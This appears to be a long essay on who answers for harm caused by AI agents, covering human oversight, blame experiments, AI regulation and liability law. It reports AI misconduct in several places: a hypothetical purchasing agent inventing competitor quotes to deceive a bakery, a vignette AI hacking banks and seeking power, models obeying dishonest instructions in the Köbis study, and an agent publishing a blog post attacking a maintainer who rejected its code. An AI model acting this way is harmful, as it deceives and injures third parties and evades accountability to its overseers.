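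Even an alert overseer may have too little time. If Vasquez had waited for Uber's software to recognise the emergency, she would have had 1.2 seconds to understand the situation and act. More time does not help if the information is wrong. At Three Mile Island, the reactor went without adequate cooling for more than sixteen hours while the operators worked from misleading readings.

Automation can also erode the skills that an overseer needs in an emergency. Two of the three pilots on Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in Airbus planes, where pilots mostly monitor the computers. Elish reports that Google decided it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem" in its self-driving cars and changed the direction of its programme.

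### Four hundred messages a day

Suppose the café chain responds to the bakery's complaint by making its manager approve every message before the purchasing agent sends it. If the agent writes 400 messages a day and the manager spends 20 seconds on each, the reviews add about two hours and 13 minutes a day to her other work.

If one message in a thousand contains an invented quote, she will see one about every two and a half working days. Over 250 working days she will approve 100,000 messages, including about 100 with invented quotes. An invented quote looks exactly like a real one on her screen. To check a quote, she would have to find the rival's actual offer, which might take five minutes.

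| Method of review | Time needed each day |
|---|---|
| 20 seconds for each of the 400 messages | 2 hours 13 minutes |
| 5 minutes for each of the 400 messages | 33 hours 20 minutes |
| 5 minutes for the 20 messages that mention a rival's price, 20 seconds for the other 380 | 3 hours 47 minutes |
| 5 minutes for those 20 messages, none for the rest | 1 hour 40 minutes |

The quickest method would also catch more lies than the 20-second review. But it requires software that picks out the right messages and shows the evidence beside each quote. The manager can't build that, but the software firm can, and the chain can refuse to use the agent until the firm has built it.

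If the chain keeps the 20-second review, it will have a record that the manager approved the agent's next lie and the time she approved it. The chain can then tell the bakery that a human checked the message. The manager has the formal power to stop a message but no practical way of knowing when she should, so most of the blame belongs to whoever designed the review. She would deserve more of it if she approved messages without opening them, or noticed the agent quoting implausible prices and told nobody.

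Her approval could also change the bakery's legal position. Its claim for deceit had failed because no human knew about the lie, but now the manager has read it. If she honestly believed the quote, the claim would still fail. If she had stopped caring whether the messages were true, the bakery could argue that her indifference was enough for deceit. A safeguard meant to protect suppliers would then have exposed her to a lawsuit.

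### Meaningful human control

The example suggests that an approval button is a poor test of whether somebody controls a system. In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven proposed a more demanding test for what they called meaningful human control. It has two conditions, which Walton summarises:

- **Tracking:** the system responds to the relevant moral reasons of the relevant people and to the relevant facts, and changes its behaviour when these change.
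- **Tracing:** its behaviour can be traced to at least one person, among those who designed or used it, who has a proper moral understanding of what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each action. If a purchasing agent reliably refuses to invent quotes, and the engineers who built it understand how it behaves under pressure, it could meet both conditions even if nobody reads its messages. An agent that lies whenever lying would save money fails the tracking condition, even if a tired manager approves the lies, because honesty towards suppliers is one of the reasons it should respond to.

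Walton thinks a system can meet both conditions while nobody makes the judgement that matters. His example is a recruiter who uses software that ranks job applicants by how likely they are to become a "high performer". She can override any ranking, and each decision is traceable to her because the firm can name her as the person who approved it. But the software learned what a high performer is from the firm's past hiring, and neither she nor anyone else asked whether that was a good standard for this job, so she has not exercised judgement about whom the firm ought to hire.

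He calls this an answerability gap. Unlike Elish's operators, who had too little control, Walton's recruiter has plenty but accepts how the software frames the choice. If the hiring turns out to be discriminatory, he expects the blame to run "downhill" to her, because she was the last person involved in the decision and is the easiest to replace.

A defender of the 2018 theory can reply that software using a biased standard of merit is not tracking the relevant moral reasons, so it is already unacceptable under the theory. Walton answers that tracking concerns how well a system follows a standard, and that somebody still has to decide on the standard and answer for it. To show that a system can follow a standard without anyone taking that responsibility, he describes software that sorts customer complaints by how likely they are to escalate, under a definition nobody disputes. The operator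 accepts the ranking without deciding how reliable a prediction must be before she acts on it.

That example shows that judgement can be missing when control is present, but it makes the missing judgement look fairly harmless. A nurse who follows a sound protocol doesn't need to have worked out its standards herself. Walton's demand is most persuasive when the standard is contestable and the stakes are high, as in hiring. The recruiter need not be the one to meet that demand, since Walton allows that someone who chose the standard earlier could answer for it. A firm could record who approved the definition of "high performer" for each kind of job, and question that person first.

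### The strike on Minab

The idea of meaningful human control came out of the debate over autonomous weapons, which also includes Sparrow's argument about robot war crimes. But armies also use AI to help people choose targets, and a human may then approve each strike without examining the evidence for it.

The war that the United States and Israel began against Iran on 28 February 2026 has made this question urgent. Newsweek reported in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026) that Maven, a military system built by Palantir, helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

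The cause is disputed. Press reports citing American officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. Palantir says there is no evidence its software was at fault, and the Pentagon had not released its findings by late November. The pace averaged one target every 86 seconds, but we can't infer from this how long anyone spent on the school, because many officers can work at once and may have selected targets long before. An inquiry would need to establish who put the school on the list, what the approving officer could see, and whether that officer had time to question it.

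### A duty to oversee and a right to stop watching

The EU AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems and tries to make it effective. The provider must design the system so that overseers can understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. The deployer must make sure overseers have training, authority and support. These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for systems such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices.

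The Act puts these duties on companies, so a regulator who found that an overseer had 20 seconds per decision could fine her employer instead of blaming her. But it sets no minimum time for a decision and no maximum workload. Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy whose 2022 work Walton discusses, argues that people often cannot do the oversight such laws require, so the laws give false assurance and make a flawed system look legitimate. He wants institutions to justify using the system at all, subject to democratic review. His criticism applies most strongly where a company can satisfy a regulator with a job title and a training certificate, and less where the regulator tests whether overseers catch errors, for instance by inserting known mistakes among the decisions they review.

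Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 takes the opposite approach and lets the person in the driver's seat stop supervising. The government can authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if a company takes responsibility for how it drives. While the self-driving feature is on, the person in the seat, whom the Act calls the user-in-charge, generally cannot be guilty of an offence arising from the way the car drives. If the car runs a red light, the regulator may fine the company or withdraw its authorisation. The company also commits an offence if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds information it should have disclosed.

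The user-in-charge remains responsible for other matters, such as insurance, and must stay fit to drive. The car can signal her to take over, and her immunity ends if she ignores the signal for too long. The Act therefore requires the car to give her enough time to prepare, and to deal safely with the situation if she does not respond. The government expects the full scheme to be running in the second half of 2027.

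Neither Vasquez nor McGee would have had this immunity, because neither vehicle would have qualified as self-driving under the Act. Uber's car was a prototype, and McGee's Autopilot was only a driver-assistance feature. A driver in McGee's position might still benefit from another part of the Act, which lets the government restrict terms such as "self-driving" in advertising to vehicles it has authorised.

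## Experiments on how people assign blame when an AI acts

Britain's Automated Vehicles Act can protect a user-in-charge from prosecution, but witnesses, journalists and jurors may still blame her. Psychologists have studied how people assign blame mostly by giving them short stories and asking them to rate how much each party is to blame. In general, people blame the user less when the system makes more decisions on its own, but they rarely conclude that nobody is to blame. They also blame the developer, and often the machine.

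### A request to make money quickly

Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, varied how much an AI decided on its own. About 160 British and American adults each read one of three versions of a story in which a man uses an AI system that hacks hundreds of bank accounts, causing millions of dollars in losses. In the first, he orders the AI to break into the bank. In the second, he asks it only to "generate money quickly", and it chooses to do so by hacking. In the third, he merely mentions that he wants money for a political campaign, and the AI decides to seek wealth and influence for itself.

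Respondents rated each party's blame from 0 to 100, so they could blame one party without excusing another. A separate group of about 160 people read versions with a careless developer.

| Version of the story | Blame for user | Blame for AI | Blame for developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| User ordered the hacking | 87 | 47 | Not in the story |
| User set the goal, AI chose to hack | 50 | 74 | Not in the story |
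| AI chose both the goal and the method | 49 | 73 | Not in the story |
| User ordered the hacking; developer had ignored a warning from its own tests | 88 | 49 | 78 |
| User set the goal, AI chose to hack; developer had not tested properly | 36 | 68 | 82 |

The user's blame fell by 37 points when the AI chose the method, but giving the AI more autonomy beyond that made no difference. Respondents still gave Brown a blame score of 49 when he had asked for nothing. They may think that anyone who uses such a system accepts some of the risk, or they may have avoided the lowest scores.

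Carro and Lagnado then showed another 160 people a version with the roles swapped. The AI told Brown to make money quickly, and he chose to hack the bank. Respondents gave the AI 26 points of blame for that instruction, about half what Brown had received for giving an AI the same instruction. Carro and Lagnado suggest that perceived autonomy may explain the difference, since a human can think of such a crime and commit it without prompting from an AI, whereas an AI may need at least a little human input to start.

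Respondents blamed the developer about equally in both versions, even though they thought the developer who had seen the warning was better able to foresee the hacking (81 out of 100) than the one who had not tested properly (62). They seem to have reasoned like a court in a negligence case, which treats what a firm should have found out much like what it knew. Carro and Lagnado suggest that people expect developers to understand their systems better than anyone else, and that they readily blame any human who had even slight control.

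Both developers were careless, however, so the experiment does not show whether people would blame a careful one. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence that they would not. American mock jurors divided fault in several stories, including one about a cloned-voice scam and one about a harmful diet plan. In both, the company behind the AI had not contributed to the harm. Participants who judged both stories assigned the company no fault in 88 per cent of their answers once the AI itself was no longer an option, though they could still blame a user or a victim.

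### Cars with two drivers

In Carro and Lagnado's story, the AI did the hacking alone. Awad, Levine and colleagues studied cars in which a person and a machine share the driving, in *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (2018; published in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2020). Each car had a main driver and a backup driver, whose job was to correct the main driver's mistakes. In the first experiment, 786 Americans read about a car that killed a pedestrian because neither driver swerved.

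| Main driver and backup driver | Score for main driver | Score for backup driver |
|---|---|---|
| Human and machine | 78 | 53 |
| Machine and human | 57 | 73 |
| Machine and machine | 68 | 69 |
| Human and human | 74 | 74 |

The scores combine ratings of blame and of how far each driver caused the death, because respondents answered the two questions similarly. The human scored higher than the machine in either role. Respondents were not lenient towards machines in general, because a machine scored over 10 points higher when its partner was another machine. When only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian, respondents gave a human 87 and a machine 84.

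A second experiment with 779 people found the same pattern. A third did not, but there the car had to hit either one pedestrian or five, so it was less clear what counted as a mistake. Awad and colleagues could not explain the bias, and respondents thought the human and the machine were equally competent. The researchers worried that juries would be too lenient with carmakers. The jury in *Benavides* put two thirds of the fault on the driver, but he had dropped his phone and was pressing the accelerator, so this bias may not have affected the verdict.

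In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) also found that people mainly blamed the driver, and examined whether this was reasonable. Their 250 participants read about a car that had driven itself without trouble for a long time, then suddenly signalled the driver to take over. The driver did not, and the car crashed. Depending on the version, the driver had been watching the road, choosing a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

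On a 100-point scale, respondents held the driver about 65 points more responsible than the car and 56 points more responsible than the manufacturer. They recognised that a distracted driver was less able to take control, but did not blame her less for it. Blame also did not differ reliably between drivers who had chosen to do something else and drivers whose minds had wandered. Only 50 people read each version, so the study could have missed small differences.

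The results for cars without shared control are less consistent. *Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) found that people blamed automated vehicles more than human drivers, however difficult the situation was. In Awad and colleagues' second experiment, respondents gave a human driving alone and a fully autonomous car about the same score, 76, for failing to swerve. They gave the autonomous car's passenger 33, though the passenger had no part in the driving. Later work described in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) found that people held humans less responsible as automation increased, partly because they thought the humans had less control.

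### Blaming the machine itself

Kneer and Christen (2024), in *Responsibility Gaps and Retributive Dispositions*, based an experiment on Sparrow's story of an aircraft that bombs surrendering soldiers. The 307 participants came from the United States, Japan and Germany. Some read that the pilot was human, and others read that it was an AI. Both groups judged the attack about equally wrong.

In all three countries, respondents held the general who had sent the aircraft more responsible when the pilot was an AI than when the pilot was human. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* (2026) reports a similar effect in teams, where people held a human more responsible for a bad outcome if the other team member was an AI. But Kneer and Christen's respondents still held the general less responsible than they held a human pilot. They also held the AI pilot morally responsible, with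 an average score above the scale's midpoint, though Sparrow had expected people to be reluctant to do so. The average responsibility assigned to the general and pilot together was about the same whether the pilot was a human or an AI. Kneer and Christen did not ask about the programmers.

Some people want to punish the machine itself. Lima, Cha and colleagues (2021), in *The Conflict Between People’s Urge to Punish AI and Legal Systems*, gave 3,315 Americans a story in which an AI program, a robot or a human, either supervised or fully autonomous, did something harmful in medicine or war. On a scale from 0 to 3, respondents' wish to punish the AI or robot averaged 1.42, compared with 2.41 for the human. They thought the machines were barely aware of what they had done, rating their awareness at 0.54 on average. Most doubted that punishment would deter a machine or give it what it deserved,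 and opposed letting machines own the assets they would need to pay compensation.

When the machine was fully autonomous, these respondents held a supervisor less responsible but held others connected with the machine, such as its manufacturer, more responsible. Carro and Lagnado's table has a similar pattern, with less blame for the user and a lot for the developer.

Lima and colleagues used rating scales, which cannot show what people mean when they blame a machine. Nguyen and colleagues asked their 199 mock jurors to explain their judgments. About 36 per cent assigned some fault to the AI in at least one story. Some thought it had some independence from its maker, or said it had deleted important files without checking with anyone. Others blamed it a little but thought the company was ultimately responsible for its failings, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that". Jurors who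 thought everyday AI systems could plan or feel were hardly more likely to blame the AI. Many who blamed it seem to have meant that it fell short of what a careful party would do, not that it had a guilty mind.

Nguyen and colleagues then told the jurors that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again, leaving the AI out. In one story, an editor used an AI system that leaked an author's manuscript. Three jurors who had given identical answers the first time now disagreed.

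| Share of the fault (per cent) | Author | AI company | Editor | AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three jurors at first | 10 | 40 | 35 | 15 |
| One juror's final answer | 10 | 55 | 35 | Excluded |
| Another juror's final answer | 12 | 47 | 41 | Excluded |
| The remaining juror's final answer | 25 | 30 | 45 | Excluded |

If the author had lost $100,000 and a court reduced her compensation by her own share of the fault, she would receive $15,000 less under the last juror's answer than under the first juror's. Jurors had blamed the AI in 97 answers, and in 71 of these at least part of its share moved to the victim or the user. Much of this came from scaling up everyone else's share to make up for the AI's, as the second juror did. In 26 answers, the victim or user received more blame than scaling alone would have given them. Some of the movement may be noise, because people often change their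 answers when asked the same question twice. The study had no comparison group to measure this.

The jurors next saw how their percentages would affect the compensation. Some learned of rules that set a threshold, so a small change in a percentage could wipe out a victim's claim or make one defendant liable for everything. These jurors crossed the threshold in only 10 of 258 answers, compared with 3 of 131 among jurors who had not heard of such a rule. One juror lowered a victim's share from 50 to 49 per cent, just enough to save the victim's claim, and gave the same reasons as before.

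### Vague goals and dishonest machines

Participants in all these experiments judged somebody else. In a 2025 *Nature* paper, *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues studied how people behave when they give the orders. They showed 597 Americans ten rolls of a die and paid them one cent for each point reported, so reporting a one as a six earned five extra cents. Some participants reported the rolls themselves, while others had to instruct a simple program to report them.

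| How the participant reported the rolls | Honest participants |
|---|---|
| Reported them in person | 95% |
| Wrote a rule for each number on the die | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train the program | about 50% |
| Turned a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | about 15% |

Turning a dial towards profit produces lies similar to those from a written rule, such as reporting a one as a six, but nobody has to state the lie. Only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest, which makes the last figure look especially bad, but the main results held when the researchers compared the numbers reported. In a second experiment, 801 people could choose whether to delegate, and those who did behaved almost the same way as people in the first. About half delegated whichever method was offered, so the dial did not draw more people into delegating in order to cheat.

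The participants had little reason to fear punishment, so the differences probably reflect how responsible they felt for the lie. Köbis and colleagues argue that vague instructions let people profit from dishonesty without having to see themselves, or be seen, as dishonest. Their questions about participants' feelings gave no clear result, so this explanation is based on how participants behaved.

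Carro and Lagnado's results suggest that a vague instruction also reduces the blame from onlookers, since Brown scored 50 for a vague request and 87 for an explicit one. The café manager who told her purchasing agent to cut costs by a tenth gave it a similarly vague goal. She may not have expected it to lie, but a less scrupulous manager could give the same instruction hoping that it would. Anyone holding such a manager to account would have to ask what she expected the agent to do, as well as what she told it to do.

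The vagueness seems to matter more than a machine's involvement. In a later die-roll experiment, 390 people wrote instructions in ordinary language. About a quarter asked for cheating, and they did not ask for significantly more of it from machines than from humans. In a tax game, people told machines to declare slightly less of their income on average (83 per cent) than they told humans to declare (85 per cent). Human agents carried out only about 25 to 40 per cent of the fully dishonest instructions, while AI models carried out about 60 per cent in the tax game and 95 per cent in the die game. The models tested, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are now old, and current ones may behave differently.

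Delegating to an AI can make people behave better rather than worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* found this in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss.

### Public opinion and fair blame

The public partly agrees with the philosophers who believe in a responsibility gap. When the AI chose to hack the bank, respondents' ratings of Brown's ability to foresee the outcome fell from 81 to 42, and they blamed him less. Matthias would approve of that reasoning but would then ask whether anyone else met the conditions for blame. Respondents instead blamed the AI, which nearly all philosophers think is a mistake, and the general in Sparrow's story, whom Sparrow excuses.

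Carro and Lagnado say their findings run counter to the responsibility gap. But Matthias's claim is about who deserves blame, not whom people blame, and he could agree that the careless developer in their study deserved it. A better test would describe a harm that nobody could have expected, such as the mix-up over the bakery's order numbers, and make clear that everyone had been careful. It would also let respondents answer that nobody was to blame.

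Blame can be unfair even if nearly everyone agrees on it. Respondents in three countries held Sparrow's AI pilot responsible to some degree, but their agreement does not make the pilot capable of deserving blame. Kraaijeveld (2019), in *Debunking (the) Retribution (Gap)*, argues that when a robot causes harm and there is no clear culprit, the urge to punish someone cannot justify doing so. Beckers and colleagues' respondents blamed drivers even though they rated those drivers as having little ability to prevent the crash. One could defend this blame by pointing to an earlier choice, as when someone who knows he has epilepsy chooses to drive. That defence works for a driver who decided to read the news, but much less well for one whose mind wandered, and not at all for one who was watching the road.

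Blame can also depend on how the AI is described. In their last experiment, Carro and Lagnado told 160 people that the AI consisted of a language model, which planned the hacking, and a tool that carried it out. When Brown had only asked for money, his blame averaged 28, compared with 50 for the same request when the AI was a single system. The new story left out his political ambitions, but an earlier version with the same request also left them out, and his blame still averaged 45.

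## Liability without fault, and its limits when the owner is missing or cannot pay

The bakery lost money because of the purchasing agent's lie, whoever deserves the blame for it. Under strict or vicarious liability, a court can make someone pay for that loss without finding that they did anything wrong. Philosophers have proposed moral versions of the same idea, in which a blameless person still owes the victim an answer. None of these approaches requires the person to be at fault, but the victim still has to identify and reach someone who can answer or pay.

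### Strict liability for careful companies

In the earlier calculation, the software firm took all the care that negligence law required, and its agents still told 20 lies a year, which cost suppliers $40,000. Under strict liability, the firm would have to bear that loss as a cost of running its agents. It still would not pay for human review, which costs more than it saves. But if the agents earned less than $40,000, the firm would have a reason to run fewer of them, which it did not have under negligence law.

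The benefit principle supports the same result as this argument from incentives, because the firm and its customers, not the suppliers, gain from the agents.

Liability without fault also leaves victims with less to prove. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, has written a model bill for American states, the *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026). The bill would treat the most powerful models as an ultra-hazardous activity, like blasting with explosives, and make their developers strictly liable for catastrophes. In its summary, the institute argues that victims cannot prove negligence when only a few laboratories have access to the evidence about design, training and safety.

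According to *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026), few American precedents establish how careful companies must be when they develop AI tools. Strict liability would make a company pay however careful it had been, so courts would not need to settle that question. Legislators would still have to decide whether to hold the developer or the deployer liable.

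Critics say that strict liability would discourage development. The best version of this objection is that a company would have to pay for all the harm its model causes but would receive only part of the benefit. For example, a laboratory that releases a model for medical research may earn a little from it while patients gain a great deal. The laboratory may therefore withhold a model that would have done more good than harm. A government could correct for this with subsidies, though it would have to guess which models deserve them.

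Strict liability can also discourage people from switching to a safer machine. Huberman (2021), in *A Theory of Vicarious Liability for Autonomous-Machine-Caused Harm*, points out that autonomous machines may be less risky than the people they replace, so deploying them is unlike keeping wild animals or using explosives. Suppose that in every thousand scans a hospital's doctors miss five tumours and a program misses three, all despite reasonable care. The hospital owes nothing for the doctors' errors. If it were strictly liable for the program's errors, it would have to compensate three patients, so it could save money by keeping the less accurate doctors. This is a good reason not to impose strict liability on every use of AI. The concern matters less for the Institute's bill, which covers only catastrophes, because few human workers could cause one.

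Strict liability still gives firms a financial reason to be careful, since a careless competitor whose agents told 100 lies would owe $200,000, five times as much as the careful firm. This makes the complaint that it punishes careful firms less convincing. The careful firm has better reason to complain that customers may mistake an order to pay for a finding that it behaved badly.

Causation is still hard to prove under any rule. If the bakery closes a year later, its owner has to show that the lie ruined it, rather than the price of flour or a new competitor. Huberman adds that when a machine keeps learning, the harm may come more from something it encountered in use than from its design.

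By contrast, Pearson (2026) would give end users a "negligence shield", arguing that AI models are too complex and change too quickly for users to predict. That is a fair point about the café manager. But if everyone involved could avoid liability by pointing to the model's unpredictability, the bakery would bear the whole loss, though it had even less chance than the manager to predict the lie.

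### The agent as an employee

Employers already pay for their employees' wrongs without being at fault, so some legal scholars want to treat AI systems like employees. Lior (2020), in *AI Entities as AI Agents*, notes that an AI system is "judgment-proof", meaning it has no money to pay what a court awards. The victim of a penniless employee can turn to the employer, and Lior argues that the victim of an AI system should be able to turn to its principal, the person or firm it acts for. The principal can take precautions, buy insurance and decide how much to use the system, whereas the victim can do little to protect herself. Lior thinks the rival comparisons, with products, animals and slaves, all lead a court to look for the human in control.

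An employer, however, is liable for an employee's conduct only if the employee committed a wrong. If a waiter faints without warning and spills hot soup on a customer, he has done nothing wrong, so the restaurant is not liable for his conduct. An AI system has no legal duties, so it is hard to see how it could commit a wrong.

Huberman takes this difficulty more seriously than Lior. Huberman argues that tort law repairs wrongs between parties who owe each other duties, so harm from a machine that owes no duties looks legally like damage from a storm. To avoid that result, Huberman proposes a new legal category for autonomous machines, as agents without legal personhood. A court would interpret the machine's behaviour as though the machine had intentions. The deployer would pay if the court found the behaviour wrongful and it happened in the course of the machine's deployment.

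Under both theories, the café chain pays for the lie, because an employee who invented the quote would have committed deceit. The theories differ over the honest agent that changed the format of its order numbers. An employee who did that would have committed no wrong, so under Huberman's theory the chain would owe the full price of the bread but no damages for the accountant the bakery had to hire. Lior favours strict liability, so the chain would owe damages for the accountant too.

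Lior's rule is easier for victims to use, but it amounts to strict liability and would discourage the hospital from buying the better program. Under Huberman's rule, the hospital would pay only when the program made an error that would be careless in a doctor. But that comparison can mislead, because a program might miss one tumour that any doctor would have noticed and catch ten that most doctors overlook. A court applying Huberman's rule would find the miss wrongful, even though patients are safer with the program.

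Cullen O'Keefe (2022), in *Law-Following AI 4*, argues against relying on vicarious liability to make AI agents behave. O'Keefe, who worked at OpenAI but was writing in a personal capacity, gives four reasons:

- A capable agent that wants to protect its principal from lawsuits may hide the harm instead of avoiding it.
- Legal scholars still disagree about which harms by AI agents a principal should answer for.
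- A victim can usually sue a human employee as well as the employer, so an AI agent would be under less legal pressure than a person in the same job.
- An agent that can work out whether its principal would be liable can already work out whether an action is illegal, so it would be simpler to require the agent to obey the law.

O'Keefe considers the last reason decisive, but it is a reason to build agents differently. It would not help the bakery if an agent built to obey the law lied anyway. The first reason is a bigger problem for Lior and Huberman because both assume that the victim will find out what happened, and a supplier that never discovers the lie will not sue.

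### Answering without being to blame

The bakery's owner may also want someone at the chain to explain what happened and apologise. In 2022 the philosopher Maximilian Kiener argued that people can, just by declaring that they take responsibility, make themselves morally answerable for harm an AI system has caused. He compared this with consent, where a patient changes what a surgeon may do by agreeing to an operation. A manager who takes responsibility similarly changes what she owes the victim. She can take responsibility before or after the harm, and doing so does not mean she deserves blame or punishment.

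Peter Lee came close to this when he accepted responsibility for not foreseeing the attack on Tay. The idea's weakness is that the person who volunteers may not know what happened. A press officer can take responsibility for the lie without being able to say why the software firm let its agent write to suppliers unchecked, and the people who do know can decline to come forward.

Trystan Goetze, another philosopher writing in 2022, thinks designers of AI systems have a duty to come forward. Goetze describes them as morally entangled with what their systems do, even when they are not to blame for it. Parents are in a similar position. A mother whose son breaks a neighbour's window will normally apologise and offer to pay, even if she was watching him properly. If she said only that it was not her fault, she would be right, but the neighbour would still have reason to think badly of her.

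Goetze's view fits a small team that built one system better than it fits the developers of a language model. An engineer who spent two months on the model's spelling has some connection to everything it later produces, but it would be odd to expect her to apologize each time it produces a false statement. The company's leaders have a stronger connection because they decided to release the model.

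### The CLAIM Act

On 7 October 2026 Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a draft bill on strict liability for AI agents, the Clear Liability for Artificial Intelligence Misconduct (CLAIM) Act, in an announcement carried by Targeted News Service. According to Stanciuc, the draft would make developers responsible for harm even if they had taken reasonable care. Wu (2026) reports in *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* that it would make it easier for third parties to sue developers.

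Trahan's draft concentrates on developers, whereas Huberman would make the deployer pay. A developer can correct a fault for all its customers at once and usually has more money, but the deployer chooses the task and benefits from the savings. One compromise is to let the victim sue either, and release the deployer if the developer can pay. The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 Senate bill on product liability, takes roughly this approach. It would let a deployer ask a court to dismiss the claim if the developer is available and solvent, according to the National Law Review's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* (2025).

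The CLAIM Act is a discussion draft, which legislators circulate for comment before introducing a bill. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* notes that the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee published a separate plan for catastrophic AI risks on the same day. The current Congress ends in early January 2027, so any bill based on the draft will almost certainly have to wait for the next Congress.

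### An agent whose operator nobody knew

Scott Shambaugh helps maintain matplotlib, a free software library that scientists use to draw charts. On 9 February 2026 an AI agent with an account called crabby-rathbun proposed a change to matplotlib's code. The agent ran on OpenClaw, a platform for autonomous agents. Shambaugh closed the proposal two days later because matplotlib does not accept contributions from such agents. The agent then published a blog post that named him, called him insecure and accused him of protecting his territory. *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026) treats the case as an example of an agent harming someone who never chose to use it.

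If a human programmer had written the post, Shambaugh could have complained to an employer or, if it contained damaging falsehoods, sued for defamation. Here he had only an account name. Somebody had presumably set the agent up, and a model provider may have been charging that person's card, but he could see none of this from the post. Courts can sometimes order a website to reveal who is behind an account, but getting an order costs far more than most people would spend over one blog post, and it fails if the operator registered under a false name.

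Open-source projects let anyone read their code and offer improvements, and their rules mostly assume that a person takes responsibility for each contribution. Manita and Amari compared the rules of six organisations.

| Organisation | What its rules provided for an agent with no human contributor |
|---|---|
| matplotlib | A ban, backed by blocking the account and reporting it to GitHub, the site that hosts the code |
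| LLVM, which makes tools for programming languages | A ban; a human must review everything, answer questions about it and be fully accountable |
| SymPy, a library for algebra | Nothing; the rules assumed that a human was operating the AI |
| OpenInfra, the Apache Software Foundation and the Linux Foundation | Nothing specific; responsibility lay with "the contributor" |

The same agent had also proposed a change to SymPy. Someone pointed out on SymPy's mailing list that the project's policy covered humans who use AI tools, and that with an agent "no human will be held accountable". Manita proposed an amendment on 13 February. The project closed the proposal without adopting it, and the matter was still unresolved in early May.

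Matplotlib's rule kept the agent's code out. But a project controls only its own code, and the agent published its attack elsewhere. Blocking an account also barely affects its operator, who can open another in a few minutes.

### Models that anyone can change

A person who runs an agent on a company's model normally has an account with that company. There may be no account for an open-weight model, whose developer has published its internal numbers, or weights, for anyone to download, run and train further. Suppose a laboratory publishes a model that refuses to write threats, a hobbyist trains the refusal away and posts the new version, and somebody uses it to extort money from a dentist. The dentist may be able to identify the laboratory, but probably not the extortionist, and perhaps not the hobbyist.

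She might be able to recover damages from the laboratory, depending on how the law treats changes made by others. Another model bill from the Future of Life Institute treats the developer as the manufacturer unless a third party "substantially and unforeseeably alters" the model. People often strip the safeguards from open-weight models, so a court could well find that change foreseeable and hold the laboratory liable.

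By contrast, the AI LEAD Act would also treat anyone who substantially modifies a system as a developer, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's explanation of the bill. The dentist could then sue the hobbyist as well, but a hobbyist is unlikely to have much money. LawAI, a research institute for law and AI policy, recommends joint and several liability for harms involving AI systems. Under that rule, the dentist could collect the full damages from the laboratory if both it and the hobbyist were liable.

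Holding the laboratory liable for what strangers do with its model would give it a reason to test, before publication, how easily someone could remove the safeguards. Testing afterwards would be too late, because the laboratory cannot recall copies that thousands of people have downloaded. But the laboratory earns nothing from most of those copies, so the benefit principle hardly applies. If laboratories had to insure against every future user, few would publish weights, and researchers and small firms would lose tools they rely on.

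It would be more reasonable to hold the laboratory liable for harms it could have made much harder to commit, for example by leaving certain dangerous material out of the training data. That rule amounts to negligence liability, so the dentist would again have to prove what the laboratory should have done. If the laboratory had done all of it, the only people she could claim against would be those she cannot find.

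### Harm larger than the company

A company known to be liable may still be unable to pay. Suppose a laboratory worth $5 billion has a model with a 1 per cent chance of causing $50 billion of harm. A $100 million precaution would halve that chance. The laboratory is strictly liable but can lose no more than it owns.

| | For society | For the laboratory |
|---|---|---|
| Loss if the harm happens | $50 billion | $5 billion |
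| Expected loss without the precaution (1 per cent) | $500 million | $50 million |
| Expected loss with the precaution (0.5 per cent) | $250 million | $25 million |
| Saving from the precaution | $250 million | $25 million |
| Cost of the precaution | $100 million | $100 million |
| Net result of taking it | gain of $150 million | loss of $75 million |

The precaution reduces society's expected loss by $250 million but the laboratory's by only $25 million, so a laboratory that cared only about money would decline it. The laboratory would need at least $20 billion to lose before the precaution was worth its cost, since half a per cent of $20 billion is $100 million, which is what the precaution costs.

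Negligence law works slightly better in this example. A laboratory that took the precaution would owe nothing even if the harm happened, so it would save the whole $50 million instead of half, but the precaution would still cost more than that.

The largest technology companies are worth far more than $20 billion, so this precaution would make sense for them. But a rich company can put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little, because courts usually do not make shareholders pay a company's debts. And no company could pay for the worst outcomes people fear from advanced AI, and in some of them no courts would be left to award damages.

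### Insurance and near misses

Compulsory insurance could restore the incentive. If the law required the laboratory to insure against the full $50 billion, a fair premium would be about $500 million without the precaution and $250 million with it. The laboratory would save $250 million by spending $100 million. Partial cover might not be enough. With $10 billion of cover and its own $5 billion at risk, the laboratory would save only about $75 million and would still decline to take the precaution.

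Insurers would also have to offer such policies and check whether the laboratory had taken the precaution. They price car insurance from millions of past accidents, but they have no past AI catastrophes to learn from. A fault in one widely used model could also produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day, whereas house fires mostly happen one at a time.

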